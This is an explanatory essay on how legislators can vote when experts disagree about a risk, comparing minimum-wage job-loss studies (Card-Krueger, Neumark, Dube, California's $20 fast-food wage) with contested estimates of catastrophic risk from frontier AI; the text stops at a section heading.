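# Legislating when experts disagree about the size of a risk: the minimum wage and frontier AI

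## What it means to legislate on a disputed estimate

Legislators often have to vote on a measure while the experts they consult disagree about its effect or about the danger it is meant to prevent. A contested estimate is one for which competent experts who have seen the same evidence give materially different values. The effect of the minimum wage on jobs is among the most heavily researched examples. A newer one is the chance that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, will cause a catastrophe. Economists can compare the number of jobs before and after many past wage increases, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count, and experts have not agreed on how to measure the risk.

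### Two votes

A Pennsylvania legislator who takes office in January 2027 will probably face a bill to raise the state's minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. International Business Times UK's *Gov. Josh Shapiro's $15 Minimum Wage Plan Could Eliminate 78,345 Pennsylvania Jobs* gives two forecasts of job losses that differ by a factor of five. The pro-business Employment Policies Institute projected 78,345, while a supporter of the increase cited a figure of about 15,600 from the state's Independent Fiscal Office.

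Some of that gap may reflect differences in the policies and jobs the two forecasts cover rather than disagreement about economics. The institute assumed that the wage would jump to $15 at once and that the state would abolish the separate, lower minimum for tipped workers. When it kept the tipped minimum, its projection fell to 55,174. The bill described in an Observer-Reporter op-ed would reach $15 in three annual steps ending in 2029, and the fiscal office analysis quoted there, with a nearly identical figure of 16,000, covers only non-tipped jobs.

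In California, State Senator Josh Becker is promoting a Frontier AI Safety Act. It would require major AI developers to spend a percentage of their research on safety, report that spending publicly and undergo independent verification. Becker argued for it, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026), by asking whether people would board an aeroplane that had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. A colleague who wants to know whether 10 per cent is the right figure will get little help from the experts. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25 per cent and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. Both groups were answering the same question, so the details of Becker's bill cannot explain a 250-fold gap. (Few passengers would board at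 0.1 per cent either, which suggests that the vote turns on more than the number.)

### Four kinds of disagreement

People describe both situations as "no consensus", and the phrase covers at least four different things.

Experts may disagree about a fact, such as how many fast-food jobs California lost after it raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains to $20 in April 2024. Better data can in principle settle that disagreement.

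Experts may disagree about the model of how causes produce effects. Economists who picture a competitive labour market expect a higher wage floor to cut jobs. Those who think employers have the power to hold pay down (monopsony) expect that a higher floor can raise pay without cutting jobs, and may even add some. On AI, Lohn reports that the concerned group found the precedent of higher intelligences driving lesser ones extinct persuasive, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to come slowly. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. New data help less here, because each side can fit the same data into its own model.

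Experts may also agree on an outcome but disagree about what it means. Richard McKenzie, in an essay for the Cato Institute (2025), discusses an estimate by the economist Jeffrey Clemens and colleagues that California's fast-food employment fell by 2.7 per cent, or about 18,000 jobs, relative to the rest of the country. Supporters of the minimum wage increase quote the percentage, which sounds small, while opponents quote the 18,000 without mentioning that the sector employs nearly three-quarters of a million people.

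Pennsylvania's fiscal office predicts higher incomes for 684,000 low-paid workers, largely at the expense of better-off consumers and some business owners, alongside the 16,000 fewer jobs. Two legislators with different values could accept all of these numbers and still vote differently, because one gives more weight to the people who lose work.

Each kind of disagreement calls for a different response. Legislators can commission data to settle a fact, and can press experts with rival models to name a result on which their predictions differ. Asking for both the percentage and the count resolves much of the argument over "small" and "large". Legislators have to weigh winners against losers themselves rather than leave it to experts.

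### Friedman's conjecture and McKenzie's reply

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the economist Milton Friedman suggested that disagreements over economic policy come mostly from different predictions about what a policy will do, and that progress in economics could in principle resolve them. He attributed the rest to basic values, "differences about which men can ultimately only fight". His example was the minimum wage. He argued that everyone wants a living wage for all, but supporters predict that a legal minimum reduces poverty by raising pay, while opponents predict that it increases poverty by putting people out of work.

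He limited the claim to "disinterested citizens" in the Western world of his day. He allowed that people who agreed about economic effects might still disagree about political and social ones, and he treated the judgement itself as an empirical statement that evidence could overturn.

McKenzie thinks Friedman was wrong to expect that evidence would bring agreement on the minimum wage. After some seventy years and hundreds of studies, he sees perhaps no more agreement on policy than in the early 1950s, and each side now has its own studies to cite. He holds that Friedman was right about the direction of the effect. He estimates, without giving a count, that upward of 95 per cent of published studies find job losses. But the losses turned out to be small, and supporters used this to argue for the policy. McKenzie adds that employers may recover the cost of a higher wage by trimming benefits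 and demanding more work. If he is right, job counts are the wrong measure of the policy's harm, because a small loss of jobs could hide a larger loss to the workers who keep theirs.

His history is weaker evidence against Friedman than it first appears, because unions and business lobbies are not disinterested citizens. Friedman also warned that economists, who can seldom run controlled experiments, would be slow to discard failed hypotheses and would see them return. The dispute over 2.7 per cent and 18,000 jobs is stronger evidence against his conjecture. Both sides can accept the same estimate and share basic values yet disagree about whether the loss is large, and Friedman's division between predictions and values has no obvious place for that disagreement.

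The pattern is nearly the reverse for frontier AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds signs of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, their written plans for managing severe risks. Bills in several American states have moved in that direction, even though estimates of the danger still differ by a factor of 250. People can evidently agree on a law without agreeing on the size of the risk, and the minimum wage suggests that agreement on the size may not lead to agreement on a law.

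### Randomness, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Lohn uses a die to separate two reasons for being unsure. Someone has seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, since one face has a star, and at most 4/6, since all three hidden faces could have stars too. Judging by the faces already seen, it is 1/3. The roll is random, and studying the die will not change that. Risk analysts call this aleatoric uncertainty. They call uncertainty about the hidden faces epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge, and looking at those faces would remove it.

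In Lohn's accounting, 1/6 of the die is evidence for a star, 2/6 is evidence against and 3/6 is unknown. The usual probability divides the evidence for by all the evidence there is:

(1/6) ÷ (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3

The answer leaves out the unknown half of the die. Two experts who both say "25 per cent" may therefore have very different amounts of evidence. One has 0.25 of the evidence for catastrophe, 0.75 against and nothing unknown. The other has 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 unknown. Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

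Repetition can remedy this kind of ignorance. Someone who rolled the die several hundred times would learn how many faces carry stars without looking at them. Economists who study the minimum wage are roughly in that position because they can observe many increases, although no two happen under quite the same conditions. Analysts of AI catastrophe have no repeated trials to learn from, so Lohn concludes that ignorance dominates their estimates.

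A century earlier, the economist Frank Knight had reserved "risk" for cases in which we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, as an insurer does (*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, 1921). He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group because the situation is largely unique. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, distinguished roulette from the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. Of the last three he wrote, "We simply do not know."

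Policy analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which the parties cannot agree on probabilities or on the model that would produce them. The definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Keeping that disagreement separate is clearer, because people who all know the odds at a roulette table can still disagree about the stakes. Whether deep uncertainty leaves a decision-maker without probabilities is disputed, and the answer matters for choosing a decision rule.

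### Not legislating is also a decision

Keynes added that practical people must act anyway, and that they behave as if they had done the calculation. A legislature that declines to act does the same. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) imagines a policymaker whose experts disagree vociferously about whether a new technology could bring disaster. He points out that "do nothing" is one of her options, and that choosing it is an implicit bet that the costs of acting would exceed the benefits.

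Congress has made such a bet on wages by leaving the federal minimum at $7.25 since 2009. Inflation has since reduced the buying power of that sum to $4.64, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Democrats' first 'affordability' remedy should be raising the federal minimum wage* (2026). In the 20 states that have set no higher minimum, the real minimum wage has thus fallen by more than a third without a vote. A legislator who expects wage floors to cause large job losses can defend that outcome more easily than one who expects small losses, but both are relying on the contested estimate.

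Congress had passed no federal AI law by the middle of October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Not legislating also assumes something about the risk, either that serious harm is unlikely or that the states and the developers will prevent it. Waiting may still be the right choice, for instance if better evidence is coming, but those who wait should explain how likely they think harm is, just as those who act should.

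### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse, but people set the threshold at very different levels. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law's threshold for catastrophe as including the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The draft bill that the AI developer Anthropic has offered to Congress uses nearly the same figures but also requires the danger to be imminent. Phillips-Robins uses the term only for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. The forecasts Lohn cites concern extinction.

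The death tolls in California's SB 53 threshold and Phillips-Robins's threshold differ by a factor of more than a hundred thousand. Extinction would meet the test in SB 53, but most events that meet it would fall far short of extinction. An event that meets the test is therefore at least as likely as extinction, and could be much more likely. A sceptic who gives extinction one chance in a thousand can consistently expect a billion-dollar cyberattack by an AI system within a few years. Some people who disagree about AI bills have different events in mind.

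### How the two cases compare

| | Minimum wage | Catastrophe from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Past events | Many federal, state and city increases over more than seventy years | None on the scale of mass deaths |
| Observing the outcome | Surveys count jobs, but isolating the law's effect takes a comparison with places it did not reach | A catastrophe would be obvious; its absence is weak evidence of safety |
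| Speed of feedback | A year or two | Indirect signs only, until the event itself |
| Reversibility | A legislature can freeze or repeal the rate | Recovery is possible after some disasters, never after extinction |
| Who holds the data | Public statistical agencies | Mostly the developers |

The difference in feedback is larger than the table shows. California's $20 fast-food wage took effect in April 2024, and by July 2025 Clemens and colleagues had released an estimate of its effect on jobs. A year without an AI catastrophe is much less informative. If a 25 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 were spread evenly over the years, it would come to about 0.4 per cent a year. The concerned group would then put the chance of getting through any given year without extinction at about 99.6 per cent, and the sceptics would put it only slightly higher, so no legislature can wait long enough for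 uneventful years to show which group is right.

Mistakes in either direction cause harm. If a minimum wage proves too high, legislators can leave it unchanged while inflation lowers its real value, but people who lost work in the meantime do not get those years back. Phillips-Robins observes that AI might find cures for humanity's worst diseases or might destroy humanity. An unnecessary restriction on AI would delay the cures, but a later legislature could lift it.

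The difference shown in the last row of the table affects how far an outsider can check a claim. For an earlier wage proposal, the Independent Fiscal Office's *Raising the Minimum Wage in Pennsylvania* combined a public federal survey of workers with the Congressional Budget Office's figures for how employment responds to pay. The Employment Policies Institute says it also followed the budget office's method, so a sceptical legislator's staff can check the assumptions and rerun the numbers. But the companies that build frontier models hold most of the evidence about them. California, New York and Illinois have responded with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California's law also protects whistleblowers, which Brookings describes as a way to get early warnings from inside the developers.

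Legislators work in the same order on both the minimum wage and frontier AI. They first find out why the estimates differ, then reduce them to a usable range and choose a rule for deciding within it. Next they settle how much evidence to demand, draft a law that will still work if the estimate is wrong, and revise it as results come in. Where nobody can yet measure the risk well, they also have to create institutions that can.

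## Finding out why the studies disagree

Economists have estimated the effect of minimum wages on jobs hundreds of times, often from the same government data on the same increases. When two studies disagree, a reader can usually trace the gap to a difference in method. The researchers may have studied different workers, compared them with workers in different places, measured the effect after a different number of years or reported the result in a different unit. Some of these choices reflect a real dispute about what happened, while others only change what the number means.

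Two economists are on opposite sides of most of the debate. David Neumark of the University of California, Irvine, has found since the early 1990s that minimum wages reduce employment among low-skilled workers. Arindrajit Dube of the University of Massachusetts Amherst finds that past increases have eliminated few jobs or none.

### Two models of a low-wage employer

In a competitive labour market, many employers bid for workers and each has to pay the going wage. A law that raises the wage cuts jobs in two ways. Employers replace some workers with machines, and they also raise prices, so customers buy less and firms need fewer staff. Dube and Lindner (2024), in *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century*, give the standard formula for the percentage change in employment when wages rise by 1 per cent:

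−(1 − s) × σ − s × η

Here s is labour's share of production, σ measures how easily employers can swap workers for machines, and η measures how strongly customers react to higher prices. In a made-up restaurant trade where s is 0.3, σ is 0.5 and η is 1, the formula gives −0.35 − 0.30 = −0.65, so a 10 per cent wage rise would cut jobs by 6.5 per cent. If σ were 0.1 and η were 0.3, the same wage rise would cut them by only 1.6 per cent. The competitive model therefore predicts job losses, but they need not be large.

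The monopsony model assumes that an employer has some power over pay. Suppose a café owner employs ten people at $15 an hour and would have to offer $16 to attract an eleventh. If she must pay everyone the same, the eleventh worker costs her $16 plus a $1 raise for each of the other ten, or $26 an hour. That worker would bring in $22 an hour, so the owner leaves the job unfilled. Now the legislature sets a minimum of $16. She has to pay the first ten $16 anyway, so the eleventh adds only $16 to her costs, and she hires. Pay and employment both go up. But if the legislature chose $23, nobody who brings in $22 an hour would be worth employing, and she would cut jobs.

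Economists long treated monopsony as a curiosity, because few low-skilled workers live in a town with a single employer. Dube and Lindner note that the idea gained support from the 1980s, after theorists showed that employers can have power over pay even when they compete, because looking for work takes time and workplaces are not perfect substitutes for one another.

A legislator can't infer which model is right from a small job loss, because it could come from a competitive market in which employers have few substitutes for labour or from a mixture of employers with and without power over pay. In the café example, the effect changes sign as the minimum rises, so results from modest increases may not hold for a large one.

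### New Jersey and Pennsylvania

In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while Pennsylvania's stayed at $4.25. David Card and Alan Krueger, in *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994), surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the increase and again late that year. The average restaurant gained about 0.6 full-time-equivalent jobs in New Jersey and lost about 2.2 in Pennsylvania. New Jersey therefore gained about 2.8 jobs per restaurant relative to Pennsylvania.

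Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It uses Pennsylvania to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the law. Nearly four-fifths of New Jersey's measured gain came from the fall in Pennsylvania, so if something peculiar to Pennsylvania caused that fall, most of the gain disappears.

In 2000, Neumark and William Wascher repeated the comparison with different data. Card and Krueger had relied on interviews with restaurant managers about their staff. Neumark and Wascher instead collected payroll records from restaurants in the same chains and areas, and found that New Jersey's employment fell by about 4 per cent relative to Pennsylvania's. The Employment Policies Institute, the pro-business group behind the larger Pennsylvania forecast, had gathered part of that payroll sample. Card and Krueger replied the same year using the payroll counts that employers file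 with the government, and found little or no effect.

This dispute was simpler than nearly all later ones because it was mostly about measurement. Both sides agreed on the question and on the comparison, so better records could narrow the disagreement. The government's counts gave an estimate closer to zero than either the first survey or the payroll re-analysis had.

### Which places make a fair comparison

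A comparison across a single border can be misleading, so Dube, William Lester and Michael Reich (2010) studied neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders across the country. Using government payroll counts of restaurant jobs, they found no sign that higher minimum wages reduced employment. They argued that neighbouring counties share a local economy, whereas states far apart may be growing at different rates for reasons unrelated to the minimum wage.

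Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *What's Across the Border?*, kept the border design but compared the two sides of commuting zones that straddle a state line, because they considered a commuting zone a better description of a local economy than a pair of counties. They found job losses where the county-pair comparison had produced a null result. Dube, Reich and colleagues (2024), responding to an earlier version of the paper in *Restaurant Employment, Minimum Wages, and Border Discontinuities*, traced the losses to the 1990s, when minimum wage increases were few and small and employment on the two sides of the borders was already diverging.

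Neumark also doubts that neighbours are the best comparison. In a lecture for the Hoover Institution, Neumark (2026) asks why Arkansas has a higher minimum wage than Mississippi when the two states are so alike. Arkansas may have raised its minimum because its economy was doing better, in which case growth would hide the job losses. California's high minimum has more to do with a century of progressive politics than with last year's economy, so he thinks comparing California with Mississippi may be the better test. Jeffrey Clemens similarly argued in a 2019 analysis for the Cato Institute that states seem to raise their minimum wages when their labour markets are growing faster than others, which would make the policy look better than it is.

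Dube's side finds a bias in the opposite direction. In *Credible Research Designs for Minimum Wage Studies*, Allegretto, Dube and colleagues (2016) examined teenage employment from 1979 to 2014. A model that assumed teenage employment would have followed parallel paths in all states without minimum wage increases showed job losses, but they found that most of these losses reflected trends that began before the increases. When they used a statistical procedure to choose which state trends to correct for, the estimated effect shrank almost to zero.

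The studies make claims about what employment would have done without the law, which nobody can observe. Researchers can check whether employment in the places they compare moved together before the minimum wage increase. A comparison that fails this test deserves little weight. Passing doesn't rule out error, because something else could have changed in the year of the increase.

### Counting the jobs around the new minimum

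Studies of restaurants or teenagers leave out most low-wage workers. In *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (2019), Doruk Cengiz, Dube, Attila Lindner and Ben Zipperer tried to count low-wage jobs of every kind. They studied 138 increases between 1979 and 2016 and sorted jobs by hourly pay in steps of $1, from $4 below the new minimum to $5 above it. A higher minimum removes jobs that pay less than the new rate. If employers simply raise those workers' pay, an equal number of jobs appears at or just above the new rate. If fewer appear, the difference is the number of jobs lost.

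They found almost no shortfall. In one version of the analysis, jobs below the new minimum fell by 1.69 per cent of total employment and jobs just above it rose by 1.66 per cent.

Those two figures come from a replication in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* (Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, 2026). Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez then varied the choices behind the figures. They accept the basic method, which compares each state that raised its minimum with states that made no change of their own over the same years. But they count jobs at all wages, reasoning that a business that closes also lays off its better-paid staff. They also question dividing the number of jobs by the state's current population. They estimate the following average changes in total employment over the five years after an increase:

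| Measure of employment | Weighted by state population | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs divided by current population | −0.13% | +0.11% |
| Jobs divided by a fixed population | −0.61% | −1.32% |
| Number of jobs (in logarithms) | −0.52% | −1.38% |

The fixed-population estimates and the unweighted estimate for the number of jobs differ from zero by more than chance would explain. Neither figure in the top row does, and the −0.52 per cent estimate is borderline.

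A hypothetical state shows why population matters. It has 1,000,000 residents and 500,000 jobs, and after a minimum wage increase it loses 10,000 residents and 5,000 jobs. It still has one job for every two residents. Whether a researcher should count the 5,000 jobs as lost depends on why the people left. If they left because the higher minimum wage made work harder to find, their departure is part of its effect. If they left because of house prices, dividing jobs by current population correctly adjusts for their departure. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez find that population tends to fall after minimum wage increases, but this correlation does not establish that the increases cause the fall. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026), which is sympathetic to their paper, asks whether many people would plausibly move away because of an increase, and whether those who leave would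 have held minimum wage jobs.

The weighted and unweighted columns can differ without either being wrong, because they describe different things. The population-weighted figures describe the experience of the average resident and depend heavily on California and New York, while the unweighted figures describe the average minimum wage increase, wherever it happened. A legislator in a small, low-wage state could reasonably find the unweighted figures more relevant.

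Losses among better-paid jobs are harder to interpret. In the unweighted estimates with a fixed population, much of the loss falls on jobs that pay at least $5 above the new minimum. Business closures could explain this, but so could a state economy that was already weakening, in which well-paid workers would have lost their jobs regardless of the minimum wage.

The losses also grow with time. With a fixed population, they reach about 1 per cent by the fifth year in the weighted estimates and about 2 per cent in the unweighted ones. Some of the 138 increases came soon after another in the same state, so the years before one increase could include the effects of the previous one. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez therefore grouped them into 80 well-separated events. This removed the suspicious dip before the increases and made the later losses larger. City Journal reports that the economist Jonathan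 Roth suspects the problem of earlier trends is worse than it appears in the paper's charts.

Their results for restaurants are more consistent. All 18 of their main estimates, including those that divide by current population, are negative and statistically significant, ranging in size from about 0.9 to 2 per cent. This is the strongest part of the critique because it does not depend on the argument about people moving away.

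It conflicts with Dube and Lindner's estimate for restaurants, though less sharply than the headlines suggest. Their elasticity is −0.03 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95 per cent interval from about −0.32 to +0.26. The older statistical method that they reject gives −0.52 with a standard error of 0.35, and an interval from about −1.21 to +0.17. The two intervals overlap considerably. Dube and Lindner's estimate is near zero, but its margin is wide enough that it rules out only a very large loss, not a moderate one.

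### Two reviews of the same literature

Legislators seldom read individual studies, so they look for reviews. In *Myth or Measurement*, Neumark and Shirley (2021) collected 70 American papers published since 1992. To avoid choosing the results themselves, they asked the researchers behind 57 of the papers which estimate best captured the conclusion, and 48 replied. About 79 per cent of the estimated employment effects were negative, and 54 per cent were negative and statistically significant at the 10 per cent level. Only 5 per cent were positive and significant.

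They compare this with coin tosses. If minimum wages had no effect, about half the estimates should fall on each side of zero, and chance would almost never produce 79 per cent on one side. They concede that the comparison is only a rough guide, because many of the studies share authors and data. (In his lecture Neumark adds that the authors of the largest positive estimate told him they no longer believed their own paper. He and Shirley kept it in.)

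Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, gathered 88 studies from the United States, Canada and Europe and reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. The median loss was small in the 72 studies published in academic journals. They classed 71 per cent of those 72 as showing a small loss, no loss or a gain, and 17 per cent as showing a large loss.

The reviewers were mostly answering different questions. Neumark and Shirley asked how often the estimates are negative, and Dube and Zipperer asked how large they are. If most studies find small job losses, it is true both that most find losses and that most find little effect.

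#### Converting the units

Most of the estimates in Neumark and Shirley's collection divide the percentage change in employment by the percentage change in the legal minimum. Dube and Zipperer divide it by the percentage change in the affected group's average wage. They call their measure the own-wage elasticity, and it can be calculated from the two effects of the law:

own-wage elasticity = (% change in employment ÷ % change in minimum wage) ÷ (% change in average wage ÷ % change in minimum wage)

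Dividing the effect on jobs by the effect on pay cancels out the change in the minimum wage and leaves the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in employment for each 1 per cent rise in average pay. Dube and Zipperer give a hypothetical example in which a study of restaurants finds an employment elasticity of −0.10 with respect to the minimum wage, and a study of retail finds −0.02. If each 1 per cent on the minimum raises average pay by 0.5 per cent in restaurants and 0.1 per cent in retail, both own-wage elasticities are −0.20. The restaurant result looked five times as bad because the law affected a larger share of restaurant workers.

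The own-wage elasticity also shows how much of a pay rise low-wage workers keep as a group. At an elasticity of −0.20, job losses cancel about 20 per cent of the extra earnings the group would otherwise have received, and at −1 they cancel the whole gain.

For workers directly affected by the minimum wage, Neumark and Shirley report a median elasticity of −0.130. Dube and Zipperer's median for published studies is −0.13. The figures look identical but are in different units. CBO, the Congressional Budget Office, converts the first by multiplying it by 1.66, the historical ratio between increases in the minimum wage and the resulting changes in pay:

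−0.130 × 1.66 = −0.216, or about −0.22

This means that when a minimum wage raises these workers' pay by 10 per cent, about 2.2 per cent of their jobs disappear. In an earlier review for the British government, Dube put the median at −0.17, and Dube and Zipperer calculate −0.20 for the studies that both teams covered. People who cite Neumark for "job losses" and Dube for "little effect" are therefore citing typical effects of nearly the same size.

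The means differ, however. Neumark and Shirley's mean for directly affected workers is −0.270, which converts to about −0.45, while the mean across the published studies that Dube and Zipperer reviewed is −0.25. A few studies with very large losses pull down the mean but barely move the median, so readers need to know which one is being reported.

The factor of 1.66 applies only to workers the law directly affects. A group that includes many people already earning more than the minimum gets a smaller average raise, so its factor is larger. Dube and Zipperer point to a small estimate, −0.07 for an entire workforce, that implies very large job losses among the small share of workers whose pay the law changed.

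#### The workers each study followed

Neumark and Shirley's results depend heavily on whom the researchers studied. The median is −0.023 in low-wage industries such as restaurants and retail, but −0.177 for less-educated workers. These results suggest that employers replace their least skilled staff with more skilled people when the minimum wage rises, so an industry can keep the same number of jobs while some workers lose theirs.

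Dube and Zipperer find nearly the reverse. In their review, the 21 published studies of broad groups of low-wage workers have a median of +0.02, and the 51 studies of narrower groups have a median of −0.17. Part of the explanation is that the two reviews define "affected" workers differently. Neumark and Shirley's directly affected workers were identified by their pay before the increase and then followed. That method captures anyone who loses a job but tends to miss newcomers who find one. Dube and Zipperer's broad group includes such studies, but also studies that count low-wage jobs, like the one by Cengiz and colleagues. In those counts, a newcomer offsets a person who left. A legislator worried about current workers therefore needs a different estimate from one worried about the number of jobs.

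Job counts also miss cuts in hours. In a working paper covered by the Free Beacon's *Minimum Wage Hurts Poor Workers, New Study Finds*, Neumark and Emma Wohl used a census survey covering 2003 to 2016. They found that low-wage workers were less likely to stay employed after a minimum wage increase, and that their hours and earnings fell. Lower earnings would contradict the usual finding that affected workers gain as a group, so measuring hours or earnings instead of jobs wouldn't settle the dispute.

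#### The studies each review counted

The reviews differ even on what share of American studies found job gains. Dube and Zipperer put it at 28 per cent in Neumark and Shirley's collection and 41 per cent in their own. To find out why, they compared the two lists paper by paper. Thirty-six studies appear on both, and the teams agreed on the sign of the employment effect in 33 of them, so they were reading the papers in the same way.

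The gap between the two lists comes from papers that appear on only one of them. Dube and Zipperer include 20 papers that Neumark and Shirley don't. Half of the 20 found gains, and 12 were published in 2021 or later. Adding all 20 to Neumark and Shirley's list would close over a third of the gap. Neumark and Shirley include 33 papers that Dube and Zipperer don't, and only five of those found gains. Dube and Zipperer left out 31 of the 33 because those papers had no usable estimate of the effect on wages.

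Requiring studies to report effects on both wages and jobs is sensible for calculating an own-wage elasticity, which needs both numbers, but it also excludes studies that mostly found job losses. Dube and Zipperer argue that without evidence that pay rose, it is hard to blame the minimum wage for a fall in jobs. That is fair, but wages may still have risen in the cases where a paper didn't report them.

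The reviews also disagree about whether estimates have changed over time. Neumark and Shirley find that newer estimates are no less negative than older ones. Dube and Zipperer find that the median estimate moved from −0.45 in the 2000s to zero in the 2020s. They think improved methods may justify giving recent studies more weight, but Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez criticize some of the best known of those studies. When a reviewer stops collecting studies therefore affects the result.

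#### Publication bias

Journals may be more likely to publish some results than others, and neither review corrects for this. If editors prefer statistically significant findings, studies that found almost no effect go unpublished and the typical published job loss is too large. Neumark and Shirley cite one meta-analysis that found little effect of publication bias in recent American studies. They also cite a 2019 paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy, which found evidence that significant results were more likely to be published, but no significant evidence that journals favoured losses over gains.

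A common test for publication bias is whether less precise studies report larger losses. Neumark and Shirley object that a more demanding research design can produce an estimate that is both closer to the truth and less precise, so the pattern can arise without bias. Dube and Zipperer's collection allows another rough check because it includes 16 studies that had not appeared in journals. Adding them moves the median only from −0.13 to −0.14. The two reviews draw on many of the same papers, so publication bias probably explains little of the difference between them, though it could still exaggerate the losses in both.

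### California's $20 fast-food wage

The newest test is California's fast-food minimum wage, which rose from $16 to $20. The new minimum is unusually high relative to the median wage. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube 2026) estimates this ratio, called the bite, at about 77 per cent.

The figures of 2.7 per cent and 18,000 jobs come from different estimates in the first version of a paper by Clemens and his co-authors. The Cato Institute's *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* gives three estimates from that version: 2.7 per cent without adjustment, and 3.2 and 3.6 per cent under different adjustments. The 18,000 jobs correspond to the 3.2 per cent estimate. The revised paper, *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), uses two government sources. After one year, the estimated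 loss is 3 per cent in the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages and 1.5 per cent in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. After two years, it is about 3.5 per cent in both. A legislator who saw only the one-year figures might have thought that the sources disagreed by a factor of two.

Dube used the same two sources. He estimated that the law raised fast-food pay by about 7 per cent. A conventional comparison with other states gave an own-wage elasticity of −0.19, which shrank to −0.04 when he reweighted those states to match California's path before the law. Across 32 versions of the analysis, the elasticity ranged from −0.29 to +0.26.

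The two teams report in different units, so their figures need converting to be compared. Multiplying Dube's elasticities of −0.19 and −0.04 by his figure of a 7 per cent rise in pay gives job losses of about 1.3 per cent and 0.3 per cent. Clemens and colleagues' result is a loss of 3.5 per cent of jobs. Dividing that by a 7 per cent rise in pay gives an own-wage elasticity of −0.5, while dividing it by the 25 per cent increase in the legal minimum gives −0.14. A campaigner could quote either figure without misreporting the result.

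After the conversion, the one-year loss of 1.5 per cent corresponds to about −0.21, which is within Dube's range, but the two-year figure of −0.5 is still well outside it. The teams disagree about how many fast-food jobs California would have had without the law, and that estimate depends on the comparison group. *We Just Created More Than 1,000 Synthetic Controls* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) has since addressed that problem. A synthetic control is a weighted blend of other places, chosen to follow the same path as California before the law. Building more than 1,000 of them makes the result less likely to depend on one convenient blend.

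Coverage is another possible source of error. The law applies only to large chains, but sector-wide counts also include restaurants that can still pay less. *We've Got You Covered* (Melo, Neumark and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence from individual establishments, which may let researchers separate covered from uncovered restaurants.

Dube also looked for a sign of monopsony. If low pay had been driving people to quit, a higher wage should make them stay, and he found that workers left their jobs at a much lower rate. This is better evidence about the model than another employment figure would be, because it tests a separate prediction, but it is not conclusive. People in a competitive market also keep a job once the law makes it pay more than they could earn elsewhere. Dube adds that lower turnover helps explain why the quarterly census shows somewhat larger job losses, presumably because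 a payroll count can include both the person who leaves and the replacement.

For now, a legislator could reasonably expect a loss of between zero and 3.5 per cent of these jobs. Even at the upper end, a 7 per cent rise in pay with 3.5 per cent fewer jobs would raise the sector's total pay by about 3 per cent, though the people who lost work would be worse off.

### A checklist for conflicting studies

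When two studies conflict, legislative staff can go through these checks with the researchers who wrote them. The first four are for differences in definition, and any disagreement that remains after them is probably about the facts.

1. **Unit.** Ask for the percentage change in jobs and the percentage change in average pay, for the same workers. If the two studies agree once both are own-wage elasticities, they never disagreed about the effect.
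2. **People and outcome.** Establish whether each study followed individual workers, counted jobs in an industry or counted all low-wage jobs, and whether it measured hours. Two correct answers can differ here.
3. **Date and policy.** Compare results for the same number of years after the increase. For forecasts, check that both assume the same final wage, the same phase-in and the same treatment of tipped workers.
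4. **Summary.** Find out whether a review reports the share of negative results, the median or the mean, and which studies it left out. Replace "small" with a number: Dube and Zipperer use the word for any loss that cancels less than 40 per cent of the potential gain in earnings.
5. **Margin of error.** If the intervals overlap heavily, the studies may be too imprecise to show a disagreement. More data would help more than another debate.
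6. **One change at a time.** Ask each team to rerun its analysis with the other's data, and then with the other's comparison group. If the data account for the gap, the dispute is about measurement, and better records can settle it. If the comparison group does, the dispute is about what would have happened without the law, and each team should show how its comparison places were doing before the increase.
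7. **A result that would count against each side.** Ask both teams to name one in advance, such as the number of fast-food jobs after three years or the rate at which workers quit. If they predict the same result, they may disagree only about how to describe it.

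## Turning conflicting studies into a usable range

Some disagreement usually remains after these checks, and legislators may have to vote before economists settle it. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, faces this problem whenever members propose a higher federal minimum wage. It turns the published estimates into a distribution rather than picking the best study. This gives Congress a central value and the chances that the true effect is much larger or smaller.

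### From eleven studies to one distribution

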